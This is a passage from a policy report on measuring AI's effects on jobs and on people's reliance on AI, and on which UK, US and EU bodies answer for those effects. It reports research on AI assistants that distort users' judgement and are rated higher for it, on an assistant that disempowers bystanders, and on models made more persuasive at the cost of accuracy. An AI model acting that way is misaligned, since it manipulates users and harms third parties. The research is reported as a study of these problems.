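Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Kulveit and colleagues treat labour's share of GDP as one sign of human influence. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), an economic analysis, estimates that the labour share in twelve industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise wages, so technology that reduced it would raise pay. The result assumes competitive markets, and the paper warns that democracy could suffer if workers own little of the capital. Its hopeful example is Norway, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. A falling labour share is therefore not proof of harm, and oil money does not always make a government unresponsive to its people.

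### What benchmarks of paid work can show

Model tests still provide part of the evidence, and some resemble real economic activity much more closely than others. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI at three levels: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society and the economy. They found that most existing evaluations were at the first level.

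Some tests at the first level use tasks that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and others in the same field compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported about 71% for its new model, GPT-5.2.

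A month after GDPval appeared, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best AI agent at launch completed only 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept, though models have improved since. In GDPval, the model gets a well-defined task and the files it needs, whereas a freelance project may take days, involve several kinds of file and fail because of one broken part. Someone who had read only one of these results in late 2025 could have concluded, depending on which one, that AI was about to replace half of office work or almost none of it.

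These benchmarks are useful early warnings. They help estimate the 30% in the example above, and a rapid rise in scores for one occupation would be a good reason for a labour ministry to watch it closely. But they do not measure the adoption rate or the change in demand. GDPval scores rose by more than 20 percentage points in three months, with no comparable change in employment in the 44 occupations. Firms were still deciding whether to buy the tools, who would check the output and who would be liable for mistakes.

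### What studies of people can show

Controlled studies measure effects at the second level. Researchers randomly give some people an AI system, withhold it from others, and compare the results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, which no benchmark of coding ability would have predicted. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

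The trial involved a small, unusual group and tools that are long out of date. METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, but reported in 2026 that many developers would not submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. This made the productivity estimate less reliable. It may also be a sign of dependence, although people may avoid working without a tool simply because it is good. As AI spreads, researchers will find it harder to recruit a comparison group that works without it.

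AISI has run experiments of this kind on persuasion and a pilot study on workplace productivity. Such studies can establish cause and effect for the people who take part, but they measure an advantage over people without the tool, and that advantage may disappear once everyone has it. Suppose a trial gave half the applicants for a job AI help with their cover letters, and those applicants got more interviews. If all the applicants had the same help, there would be no more interviews than before, and employers might stop reading cover letters.

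Researchers can also study how people use AI outside the laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for "situational disempowerment", where an exchange risks distorting users' view of reality, leading them to judgements that are not really their own, or prompting them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly. A company that trained its models on user approval could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse.

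The study distinguishes effects on individual users from the more permanent, structural disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it does not treat deference to an AI system as harmful in itself. But it suggests that the individual effects could lead to the structural ones. If teams of humans and AI outcompete humans working alone, while the humans in those teams use their own judgement less, important work could drift away from what people value. Conversation records cannot show whether this is happening, because they cover only the conversation itself.

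### Measuring groups and institutions

Some researchers have started to test how AI assistants affect people other than the user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an assistant that helped one person while a bystander shared the same space. The help reduced the bystander's ability to affect their surroundings in between 27% and 96% of the simulated settings, depending on the assistant's goal and what it could do. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. The simulation is far too simple to forecast effects in a real economy, but it shows how a test with only one user can miss harm to a third party.

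An auditor could also test an institution, up to a point, by slipping deliberate errors into an AI system's recommendations and counting how many the officials catch. According to one comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online discussion of such methods, this would find the obvious failures but miss the institutional ones. An official may spot an error and say nothing for fear of liability, or report it to an office that takes months to act.

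For society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the amount those systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking how much popular content people still create, and the complexity of new laws as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand them. Some of these would be hard to define, let alone count. For example, if a manager approves an AI system's plan after two minutes' thought, it is debatable whether the manager made the decision.

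The data for such measures are in company accounts, payrolls, tax returns and case files. A testing institute can ask for these records but generally has no power to demand them. Some statistics offices, tax authorities and regulators can demand the records they need for their own work.

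## Who is responsible for AI's effects on jobs?

Labour ministries are responsible for employment in general, and since 2025 the British and American governments have asked several bodies to study how AI is affecting it. None of the bodies described below has a specific duty to reduce labour displacement. Economists disagree about how much displacement there has been.

### What the evidence shows

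By late 2026 researchers had found no clear effect of AI on total employment. They had found worrying signs for young people in occupations such as programming, but disagreed about whether AI was the cause.

The best-known evidence of harm is Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. The paper compared workers within the same firm, so the result is not simply due to exposed workers being in struggling companies. But even a healthy firm might have stopped hiring junior programmers because it had hired too many during the pandemic.

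A King's College London study of British job adverts and LinkedIn profiles similarly found that firms whose staff were highly exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5% on average and junior positions by 5.8%, according to Vickers in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?* (The House magazine).

Other careful studies found almost no effect on jobs. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. This design is stronger in one respect, because it measures who uses AI, while most studies measure only whether AI could do the work. They found no measurable effect on earnings or hours, even among daily users. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, examined 33 months of American data and found that the mix of occupations was changing no faster than in earlier technological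 transitions. It suggested that rising interest rates, which hit finance, information and professional services hardest, could explain much of the fall in hiring.

More recent British figures also show no general collapse in employment. In *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, Serôdio analysed official data up to March 2026 and found that occupations highly exposed to AI had grown between 1.7% and 6.1% faster than barely exposed ones since ChatGPT's launch. They were also growing faster before the launch, so he does not attribute the difference to AI. He also cites a study of 21,600 American firms in which those that spent most on AI expanded their workforce by about 10% compared with firms that had not adopted it. This may be because growing firms have more money to spend on AI.

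These findings can be reconciled. If young workers in the most exposed occupations made up 2% of all employees, a 13% fall in their numbers would reduce total employment by only about 0.3%. A fall that small could easily go unnoticed in national employment figures, especially if employment among older workers was rising.

Adoption is also recent. The share of British businesses with ten or more employees that use AI rose from about 12% in late 2023 to 35% in 2026 (Mitchell, *AI adoption rises in UK without widespread job losses*, 2026). Only 15% told the Office for National Statistics (ONS) that more than half their staff used it daily, a figure the ONS treats as an early indication. Around half of firms said AI had not changed their headcount, and only about 1% reported an increase (ITPro, *UK firms are automating roles*).

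#### Two American figures

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Fortune article of December 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals a month across the economy. The count relies on the reasons employers gave, and they may blame AI for layoffs caused by overhiring or keep quiet about AI to avoid a dispute with staff. It also leaves out people who were never hired, and the payroll evidence suggests that much of the harm may fall on them. The bank estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would imply, but people laid off from jobs such as copywriting are unlikely to move into it in large numbers.

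The other figure is employees' share of national income. The International Business Times reported in December that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. The measure excludes self-employed people's earnings, which is partly why it is lower than the labour share of around 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use.

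Workers can earn more even as their share of national income falls. If national income grew from 100 to 110 and employees' pay from 50 to 54, pay would have risen by 8% while its share fell to 49%. Economists also cannot tell from the share alone why profits grew faster than pay. The share has drifted down from around 58% in 1970, so much of the decline happened long before generative AI. To isolate AI's effect, economists would have to compare firms or industries that adopted AI with similar ones that did not.

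### The United Kingdom

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs jobcentres and pays unemployment benefits, so it would deal with many of the consequences if AI rapidly displaced workers. In late 2025 Diana Johnson, then employment minister, told Parliament that the department had made "no current assessment" of AI's potential impact on employment, but that the government was planning for a range of outcomes. A Whitehall source told Vickers that officials had commissioned several pieces of research, but none for publication.

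Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched the AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026. Its job was to monitor AI's economic effects and advise on when new policies were needed, Markson wrote in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (2026). It would also lead a wider government programme to prepare for changes in the labour market. The unit's expert panel included Mike Clancy, who leads the trade union Prospect, and the economist Daniel Susskind.

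At launch, the unit published its first review of the evidence, the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026). The review concluded that hiring was falling faster in occupations more exposed to AI, but that nobody had established the cause. For example, the number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024. But hospitality, which AI affects relatively little, accounted for 53% of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

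The assessment proposed monitoring six sets of indicators, covering AI's capabilities, its adoption, changes within jobs, gains and losses for different groups, the wider economy, and new occupations. This would be a sensible early-warning system, but publication was "subject to agreement across government".

#### AISI's productivity trial

The AI Security Institute (AISI) hosted the unit's research arm. AISI's *AI and the future of work* describes one of the arm's early studies, a randomised trial. Researchers recruited 500 people online and divided four work tasks among them at random. None of the tasks needed specialist knowledge. Some participants could use a large language model released in early 2025, and the rest worked without AI.

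| Task | Quality | Time taken | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Drafting technical specifications | +23% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Planning and prioritising work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Interpreting information for others | No clear change | −42% | +102% |
| Average of all four | +25% | No clear change | +61% |

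"Points per minute" is a participant's score divided by the time taken. The averages hide large differences between tasks, and the institute calls the results preliminary because the sample was small. If participants were split evenly between tasks, each task had only about 125 people, including those working without AI. An AI system did most of the grading and agreed least with human graders on the planning task, so inconsistent grading may have hidden a real effect there.

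The trial measured productivity, not job losses. An employer whose analysts can explain a set of figures in 42% less time may ask for more explanations or employ fewer analysts. AISI acknowledges that it cannot say whether gains on separate tasks would add up to gains for whole occupations. It planned to test AI agents on the same tasks with very little human help, which would be closer to measuring what an employer could automate.

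#### Who has the expertise?

Lord Pitkeathley, a Labour peer, asked ministers on 25 February 2026 how they would speed up the research on AISI's agenda into economic threats from labour market changes (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2026). He was concerned that the government had not tested a scenario in which AI destroyed jobs much faster than it created them, and suggested a stress test.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then asked whether an institute set up mainly for frontier AI safety had the expertise and "dedicated resource" to assess such risks. Lord Leong, answering for the government, called the Future of Work Unit the government's centre of expertise and said AISI was "well placed to work with this unit". He did not say what expertise AISI had. On the stress test, he pointed to plans to train ten million workers in AI skills.

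Clement-Jones had a good point. The trial suggests AISI can run experiments on how people work with AI, but studying job displacement mainly requires labour economists with access to tax and payroll records. The government seems to have accepted this, because within four months it had moved the subject to an institute focused on economics.

#### The AI Economics Institute

The AI Economics Institute absorbed the unit and its work programme in June 2026. The Treasury and the technology department set up the institute jointly, with the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson as chair. Johnson has said he expects AI to replace many people doing relatively routine work, including early-career white-collar workers (Wong, 2026, *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China's 'over-automation' problem*).

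The institute follows AISI's model. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), states that the institute is "not a policy-setting body" and that departments remain responsible for policy. Johnson can therefore warn ministers that an occupation is in trouble, but ministers have to decide what to do.

The UK government's research plan for the institute, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), is much closer to what Pitkeathley wanted. The institute intends to build dashboards for departments and, with AISI and the Bank of England, to model a range of outcomes for employment and the public finances. It promises to publish only "selected analysis", so the public may not see the dashboards. The government has separately published *AI Scenarios 2030*, in which one scenario, "Take-Off", brings widespread labour displacement. A stress test would need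 to go further and work out, for instance, how many new benefit claims jobcentres could handle in a month.

Business data are a weaker part of the plan. The government has asked companies to share aggregated information on how AI is changing roles, skills and employment, but participation is voluntary, according to *AI and the workforce* (2026) by the law firm CMS. The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* lists the 33 organisations that had signed up by June. Few are small firms, and some, including Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, sell AI products. BT, which also signed up, announced plans in 2023 to cut up to 55,000 jobs by 2030 and expected AI to replace about 10,000 of them. Its data could be valuable if it shares enough detail.

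Employers planning at least 20 redundancies at one site within 90 days must already notify the government in advance, and the official form lets them give new technology as a reason. The government could publish regular figures on those reasons, broken down by industry, at little cost. Like Goldman's count, these figures would depend on what employers choose to say, and they would not distinguish AI from new machinery. The institute's plan to work with the tax authority and the ONS is more promising, because it could compare changes in pay and employment at firms that adopt AI with changes at firms that do not.

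#### Responsibility since July 2026

Andy Burnham's government broke up the technology department in July 2026. It moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, which does not mention the AI Economics Institute. The Treasury is still one of the institute's two parent departments, but it is unclear which department replaced the technology department as the other.

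Andrew Western, the employment minister at the Department for Work and Pensions, has the most clearly stated responsibility. His brief covers the labour market, including "the impact of AI", according to the UK government's *Minister of State (Minister for Employment)*. Kate Dearden is Minister for the Future of Work in the business and science department, according to the government's *Kate Dearden MP*. A minister for AI also attends Cabinet and leads a new AI taskforce.

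These posts partly follow the Pissarides Review, a three-year research programme whose 2025 final report recommended a Future of Work minister and a dedicated unit at the centre of government. In *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026), the Institute for the Future of Work, which hosted the review, welcomed the changes.

In November, Western told Parliament in a written answer that there was "little evidence" that employers were replacing workers with AI (UK Parliament, *Employment*, 2026). This is a fair description of total employment, but the question was about young workers, and the answer leaves out the unresolved evidence on them. Western also said that the government was monitoring entry-level jobs and had given the AI Economics Institute £23 million. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the same Budget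 package included £120 million for AISI. The two sums may cover different periods.

Most of the practical help Western listed was training. All British adults can take free AI courses, some of which last about 20 minutes, according to Gresham College's *Professor Daniel Susskind advises Government's new AI and Future of Work Unit*. Short courses may help an office worker use AI in her current job, but they will do much less for her if her employer no longer needs that job. Carsten Jung of IPPR, a think tank, told Vickers that the benefits system discourages people from retraining before they lose their jobs, because they would have to live on savings or very low benefits.

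### The United States

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the Department of Labor most of the federal work on job displacement. It called for an AI Workforce Research Hub to publish regular analyses and plan for different scenarios. It also recommended that the department use existing discretionary funds to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, and that it explain to states which of these workers qualify for help.

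The plan gave these tasks no new budget or deadline. The department's early results mostly concerned training. In August 2025 it encouraged states to spend federal workforce grants on AI skills, and in February 2026 it published a voluntary framework for AI literacy courses. Like the British courses, these measures mainly prepare people to use AI at work.

The plan relied on three statistical agencies for measurement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Labor Department, publishes monthly figures on employment and unemployment. The Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses about their use of AI, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates the national accounts. Together they can show that employment in an occupation has fallen and that firms in the same industry have adopted AI, but showing that AI adoption caused the fall requires linked records like those the Danish researchers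 used.

BLS also publishes ten-year employment projections and has begun to account for AI in them. In 2025 it projected that between 2023 and 2033 the number of software developers would grow by about 18%, while the number of insurance claims adjusters and examiners would fall by about 4%. BLS assumes, based on past experience, that technology changes employment gradually, which is reasonable for ordinary planning but makes the projections a poor warning of sudden displacement.

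The bureau used to collect more useful data through its Mass Layoff Statistics programme, which asked employers why they had made large layoffs and included automation as a possible answer. BLS ended the programme in 2013 because of budget cuts. The bureau's regular figures have also proved vulnerable. President Trump dismissed the head of the bureau in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, and that autumn's government shutdown stopped staff from carrying out the October household survey.

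#### Proposals to make employers report

American employers with at least 100 staff generally have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but federal law does not require them to say whether AI was a reason. In March 2025 New York added a box to its notice form for employers to tick if technological innovation or automation contributed to the layoffs. Nearly a year later no employer had ticked it, according to Bloomberg. Perhaps none of the layoffs involved automation, but employers also had little incentive to disclose it because doing so could bring bad publicity.

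In November 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Large companies and federal agencies would report four numbers to the Labor Department every quarter:

- people they had laid off mainly because of AI
- people they had hired because of AI
- positions they had left unfilled because of AI
- people they were retraining because of AI.

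The department would then publish the totals. The count of unfilled positions would be the most valuable, because layoff figures miss young people who never got a job. It would also be the hardest to verify, because a manager may have several reasons for not replacing a retiring colleague, and a government inspector could rarely prove which one mattered most.

The Senate sent the bill to committee, and it places no duty on employers unless it becomes law. Unless Congress passes either the bill or the workforce monitoring proposed in Obernolte and Trahan's draft framework, national figures on AI layoffs will continue to come from private counts like Goldman's.

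### The European Union

The European Commission has an employment department, but the EU's treaties leave most employment policy to member states, which run benefits and jobcentres. The Commission can propose minimum standards for working conditions, coordinate national policies and spend EU funds.

The AI Act classes AI systems used to decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss as high-risk, so their suppliers and users have extra obligations. These rules do not cover an employer's decision to replace staff with AI.

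Eurofound, an EU agency in Dublin that studies living and working conditions, runs the European Restructuring Monitor. Its researchers use news reports and company announcements to track large job losses and gains, usually of at least 100 jobs. This gives the EU a public record that the United States lacks, but it misses small firms and people whom companies did not hire. EU law could supply better data. It requires employers planning collective redundancies to notify a national authority and explain their reasons, so authorities already receive much of the necessary information.

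The EU's European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers also helps pay for retraining, career advice and new businesses after a major restructuring. Its rules explicitly cover job losses caused by automation, as well as by trade, financial crises and digitisation. A member state can normally apply when at least 200 workers have lost their jobs within a few months. The Commission examines the application, and the European Parliament and national governments must approve the money.

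The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers is the closest thing in the three jurisdictions to a public fund for people displaced by AI. In 2024 the EU cut the fund's annual ceiling from €186 million to €30 million, in 2018 prices. At €5,000 a person, that would help only 6,000 workers a year across the EU's 27 countries. The much larger European Social Fund Plus also supports training, but national and regional authorities plan most of its spending years ahead.

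Two international organisations provide figures that let governments compare their countries with others. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, estimated in 2025 that one in four workers worldwide was in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, and that about 3% were in the most exposed group. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, surveys employers and workers about AI and estimates its effects on productivity. Neither has the power to make an employer or a finance ministry respond to its findings.

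### The five-part test applied to jobs

The table applies the test of ownership to the body in each jurisdiction that comes closest to being responsible for labour displacement.

| Condition | UK: Department for Work and Pensions | US: Department of Labor | EU: European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated duty | Partly: the employment minister's brief includes AI's impact | Partly: a general duty to promote workers' welfare, plus tasks in the Action Plan | Partly: a treaty aim of high employment, which member states mainly pursue |
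| Measurement | Partly: ONS data, with the AI Economics Institute still building its own | Partly: strong employment data, but no official count of AI layoffs | Partly: Eurofound and national statistics |
| Power to act | Yes, with Treasury money | Partly: training grants, with larger measures needing Congress | Partly: proposing laws and using EU funds |
| Staff and money for this risk | Partly: mostly for research and AI training | Partly: existing training funds, with no new budget in the plan | Partly: a small fund that also covers other causes |
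| Someone who answers for it | Yes: the employment minister | Yes: the Labor Secretary | Partly: a commissioner for EU programmes, national ministers for the rest |

The British department comes closest to being responsible for AI's effects on jobs. One of its ministers has a published brief that includes "the impact of AI", and the department can change benefits and employment support across most of the country. But the brief could require little more than monitoring, and no published target defines what level of displacement would count as failure. The 1913 law that created the US Labor Department gives it a general duty to promote wage earners' welfare and improve their chances of profitable employment. That duty is broad enough to cover displacement by AI, but the department doesn't have a large enough budget to address everything the duty covers.

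Governments have the legal power to respond to AI's effects on jobs, which they lack for the release of dangerous models. A parliament or congress can tax, subsidise, fund retraining or pay benefits on whatever scale it chooses. The main gaps are in detecting job displacement early enough and deciding who must then act.

### Who could act if displacement were rapid?

A slow rise in displacement might not look like an emergency. Vickers reports that the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, modelled several futures for the UK. In the one it thought most likely, AI displaces nearly 1.5 million workers over several decades, and extra redundancies peak at close to 100,000 a year around 2040. British employers normally make roughly 400,000 people redundant a year, so even that peak could resemble a mild downturn. In the worst scenario, which the institute thought unlikely, three million people lose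 their jobs and extra redundancies peak at 274,000 a year in the mid-2030s.

If a British government recognised an emergency, the Treasury could act quickly. In March 2020 it announced the furlough scheme, which paid most of the wages of people whose work had stopped because of the pandemic. Employers could apply within a month. Furlough suited jobs that were likely to come back, but a government might waste a great deal of money using it for jobs that AI had permanently replaced.

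The Future of Work Unit was responsible for advising when new policies were needed, and the AI Economics Institute took over its work. But neither the unit's assessment nor the institute's plans set a threshold at which ministers must respond, so the decision depends on whether the Chancellor and Prime Minister consider the problem urgent. At the end of November, Kendall wrote in *Prepare or decline* (2026) that AI had not so far been a top priority for government. She is no longer technology secretary and has an interest in saying so, but she launched the unit and knows the subject well.

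The United States automatically extends unemployment benefits in a state by up to 13 weeks when the share of insured workers claiming them averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. Officials do not need to prove why people lost their jobs. A collapse in one white-collar occupation would probably not reach this threshold. Any larger response would need approval from Congress, which in 2020 approved extra benefits within weeks of the first pandemic layoffs.

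In the EU, a national government would have to act first, by using its own budget or applying to the adjustment fund. The EU can also borrow on a larger scale if governments agree. In 2020 it created SURE, which lent member states up to €100 billion to support short-time work and similar measures. The scheme has since closed.

It is debatable whether a trigger should depend on proof that AI caused the job losses. Proof could take years, given how long economists have argued over the payroll data. Workers who lose their jobs need income support whatever the cause, but the cause matters for longer-term policy. Lower interest rates might revive hiring after an ordinary downturn but do little for an occupation that AI has replaced. Governments could reasonably pay benefits based on job losses alone while they investigate which retraining or tax changes would help.

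In July 2026, more than 200 economists called for urgent policies on AI and the workforce, warning that governments could not "improvise" their institutions during the transformation (Human Resources Director, *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*, 2026). Existing arrangements are least suited to young people looking for a first job, for whom the evidence of harm is strongest. A graduate who cannot find a job does not appear in a redundancy notice, usually cannot claim American unemployment insurance because she has no work history, and does not count towards the 200 dismissals required for support from the European fund. EU governments have made a non-binding commitment that young people should receive an offer of work or training within four months of becoming unemployed. The British youth guarantee, as Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, announced it in 2025, would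 offer paid work only after 18 months on benefits.

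## Who is responsible for people's growing reliance on AI for knowledge and judgement?

No public body in the United Kingdom, the United States or the European Union has a specific duty to stop people from becoming too dependent on AI for knowledge and judgement. Several bodies regulate chatbots or the professions that use AI, but most can act only when something else has gone wrong, such as a chatbot producing illegal content or a company making a false claim.

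Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds and 64% of adults had used an AI chatbot in the previous six months, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. More than a third of the children who used chatbots did so every day, though these figures don't measure how much people depend on chatbots.

Researchers have studied several kinds of dependence on AI. People may lose a skill, stop checking answers, or come to rely on a chatbot emotionally, and a society may get its information from a few AI systems. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

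### Loss of skill

In the clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four endoscopy centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

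The doctors were experienced, so the result is not about beginners who never learned the skill. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, so busier doctors might have missed more growths anyway.

An experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey gives stronger evidence of cause and effect (Bastani et al., 2025). Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those who practised without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

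Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 found a gain, almost no difference and a loss. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* describes eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with the company's own Gemini tutor. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil up to about the 60th percentile, and stronger pupils gained most. In *One Click Away*, a study of 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low found that practice software produced similarly small gains with and without an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues studied courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course, enough to move an average student down to about the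 36th percentile.

The trials differed in country, age group, software and supervision, so they don't show which difference mattered. Supervision and software design may have, since the Turkish students did no worse in the exam when the chatbot withheld the answers. If so, loss of skill depends partly on choices that schools and developers can change.

### Accepting answers without checking

People can retain a skill and still not use it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

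Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found a smaller effect among 758 management consultants. They designed one task so that the AI model of the time would probably get it wrong. About 84% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used AI. Newer models would make fewer mistakes of this kind, which makes trusting them more reasonable but also gives people less practice at noticing the mistakes that remain.

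Evidence from everyday life is weaker because it mostly relies on self-reports. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports that two-thirds of respondents in a British survey said they trusted language models for health information. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a survey by the price-comparison company Uswitch in which 18% of adults said they had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion. Uswitch is not a research body, and its figure may include people who acted on good advice about minor matters, which is little cause for concern.

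AISI and several universities ran the largest experiments on whether chatbots can change people's minds. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

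A separate study in the journal Nature assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Participants in such experiments have agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which many people would never do at home. A small average shift could still decide a close election if it happened on a large scale.

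But AISI also found, in randomised trials with 2,858 people, that talking to an ordinary chatbot about political issues increased accurate beliefs as much as searching the internet did. A survey by the same researchers estimated that 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for political information in the week before the 2024 election. Together, these studies suggest that the effect on voters depends heavily on how a developer trains and instructs its model, which users cannot see.

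### Emotional reliance

People attached to a chatbot may be less willing to question its advice. In a survey of 2,028 British adults, AISI found that a third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. AISI also studied a Reddit community for users of CharacterAI, a companion app. Negative posts rose sharply when the service went down, and some users described symptoms of withdrawal. People who post about an app are probably more attached to it than most users, so these posts do not show how common withdrawal is among users overall.

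Ofcom found that 9% of British 8- to 17-year-olds who use chatbots have used them for company or someone to talk to. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 adults and found that heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. However, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

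### A society with few sources

When one newspaper makes a mistake, its readers may learn the truth from another. But if most people ask the same two or three AI assistants, one developer's change to how its model handles a disputed subject could give millions of people a different answer overnight.

The best evidence on this so far comes from creative writing. In a study of 293 writers, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some of them story ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the resulting stories more highly, particularly those by less creative writers, but these stories were also more alike than those written without AI ideas.

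People in Britain do not yet rely on only a few news sources. A fifth of adults use AI tools to follow the news, but adults see an average of about 12 news sources a month, according to Ofcom figures in Telecompaper's *One fifth of UK adults use AI tools to access news*. That number could be misleading, though, if people increasingly encounter those sources through an AI summary.

### The United Kingdom

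Ofcom has the most relevant powers in Britain because it enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which makes certain online services assess and reduce risks to their users. The Act applies to services where users share content with each other, to search services, and to services that publish pornography. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it interacts only with its user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

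Two chatbots can therefore pose a similar risk while only one comes under the Act. In the Crime and Policing Act 2026, Parliament gave ministers power to close this gap. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a consultation in December on how to use that power (*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The government plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027. Ofcom could then fine the newly covered companies up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

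The new duties would concern illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or encouragement of suicide. They would not protect an adult who gradually stops thinking about the lawful answers a chatbot gives. The department does recognise part of the difficulty in its announcement, which is that harm is hard for regulators to find when chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours.

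Ofcom's grounds for acting against AI companion services can be narrow. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into whether Novi, which runs a companion chatbot service, had proper age checks for pornography, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). The service had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK. Adults' attachment to its characters would not have been a reason to investigate.

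Ofcom also has a duty to promote media literacy, which since 2023 has included helping people judge whether online content is reliable. This is the closest British law comes to a duty to reduce people's reliance on AI for knowledge and judgement. Ofcom carries it out mainly through research, advice and campaigns, and cannot use it to make a company redesign its chatbot. Its discussion papers include *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), on AI companions, and *The Era of Answer Engines*, on the shift from search results to AI-written answers. The second states that it does not require providers to do anything.

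Ofcom has 450 people working on online safety. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that it would need more, particularly to enforce a planned ban on social media for children (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He also promised to share measures of how people's experience online was changing. With that workload, Ofcom is unlikely to give much attention to adults who are content with their chatbots.

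#### Schools and doctors

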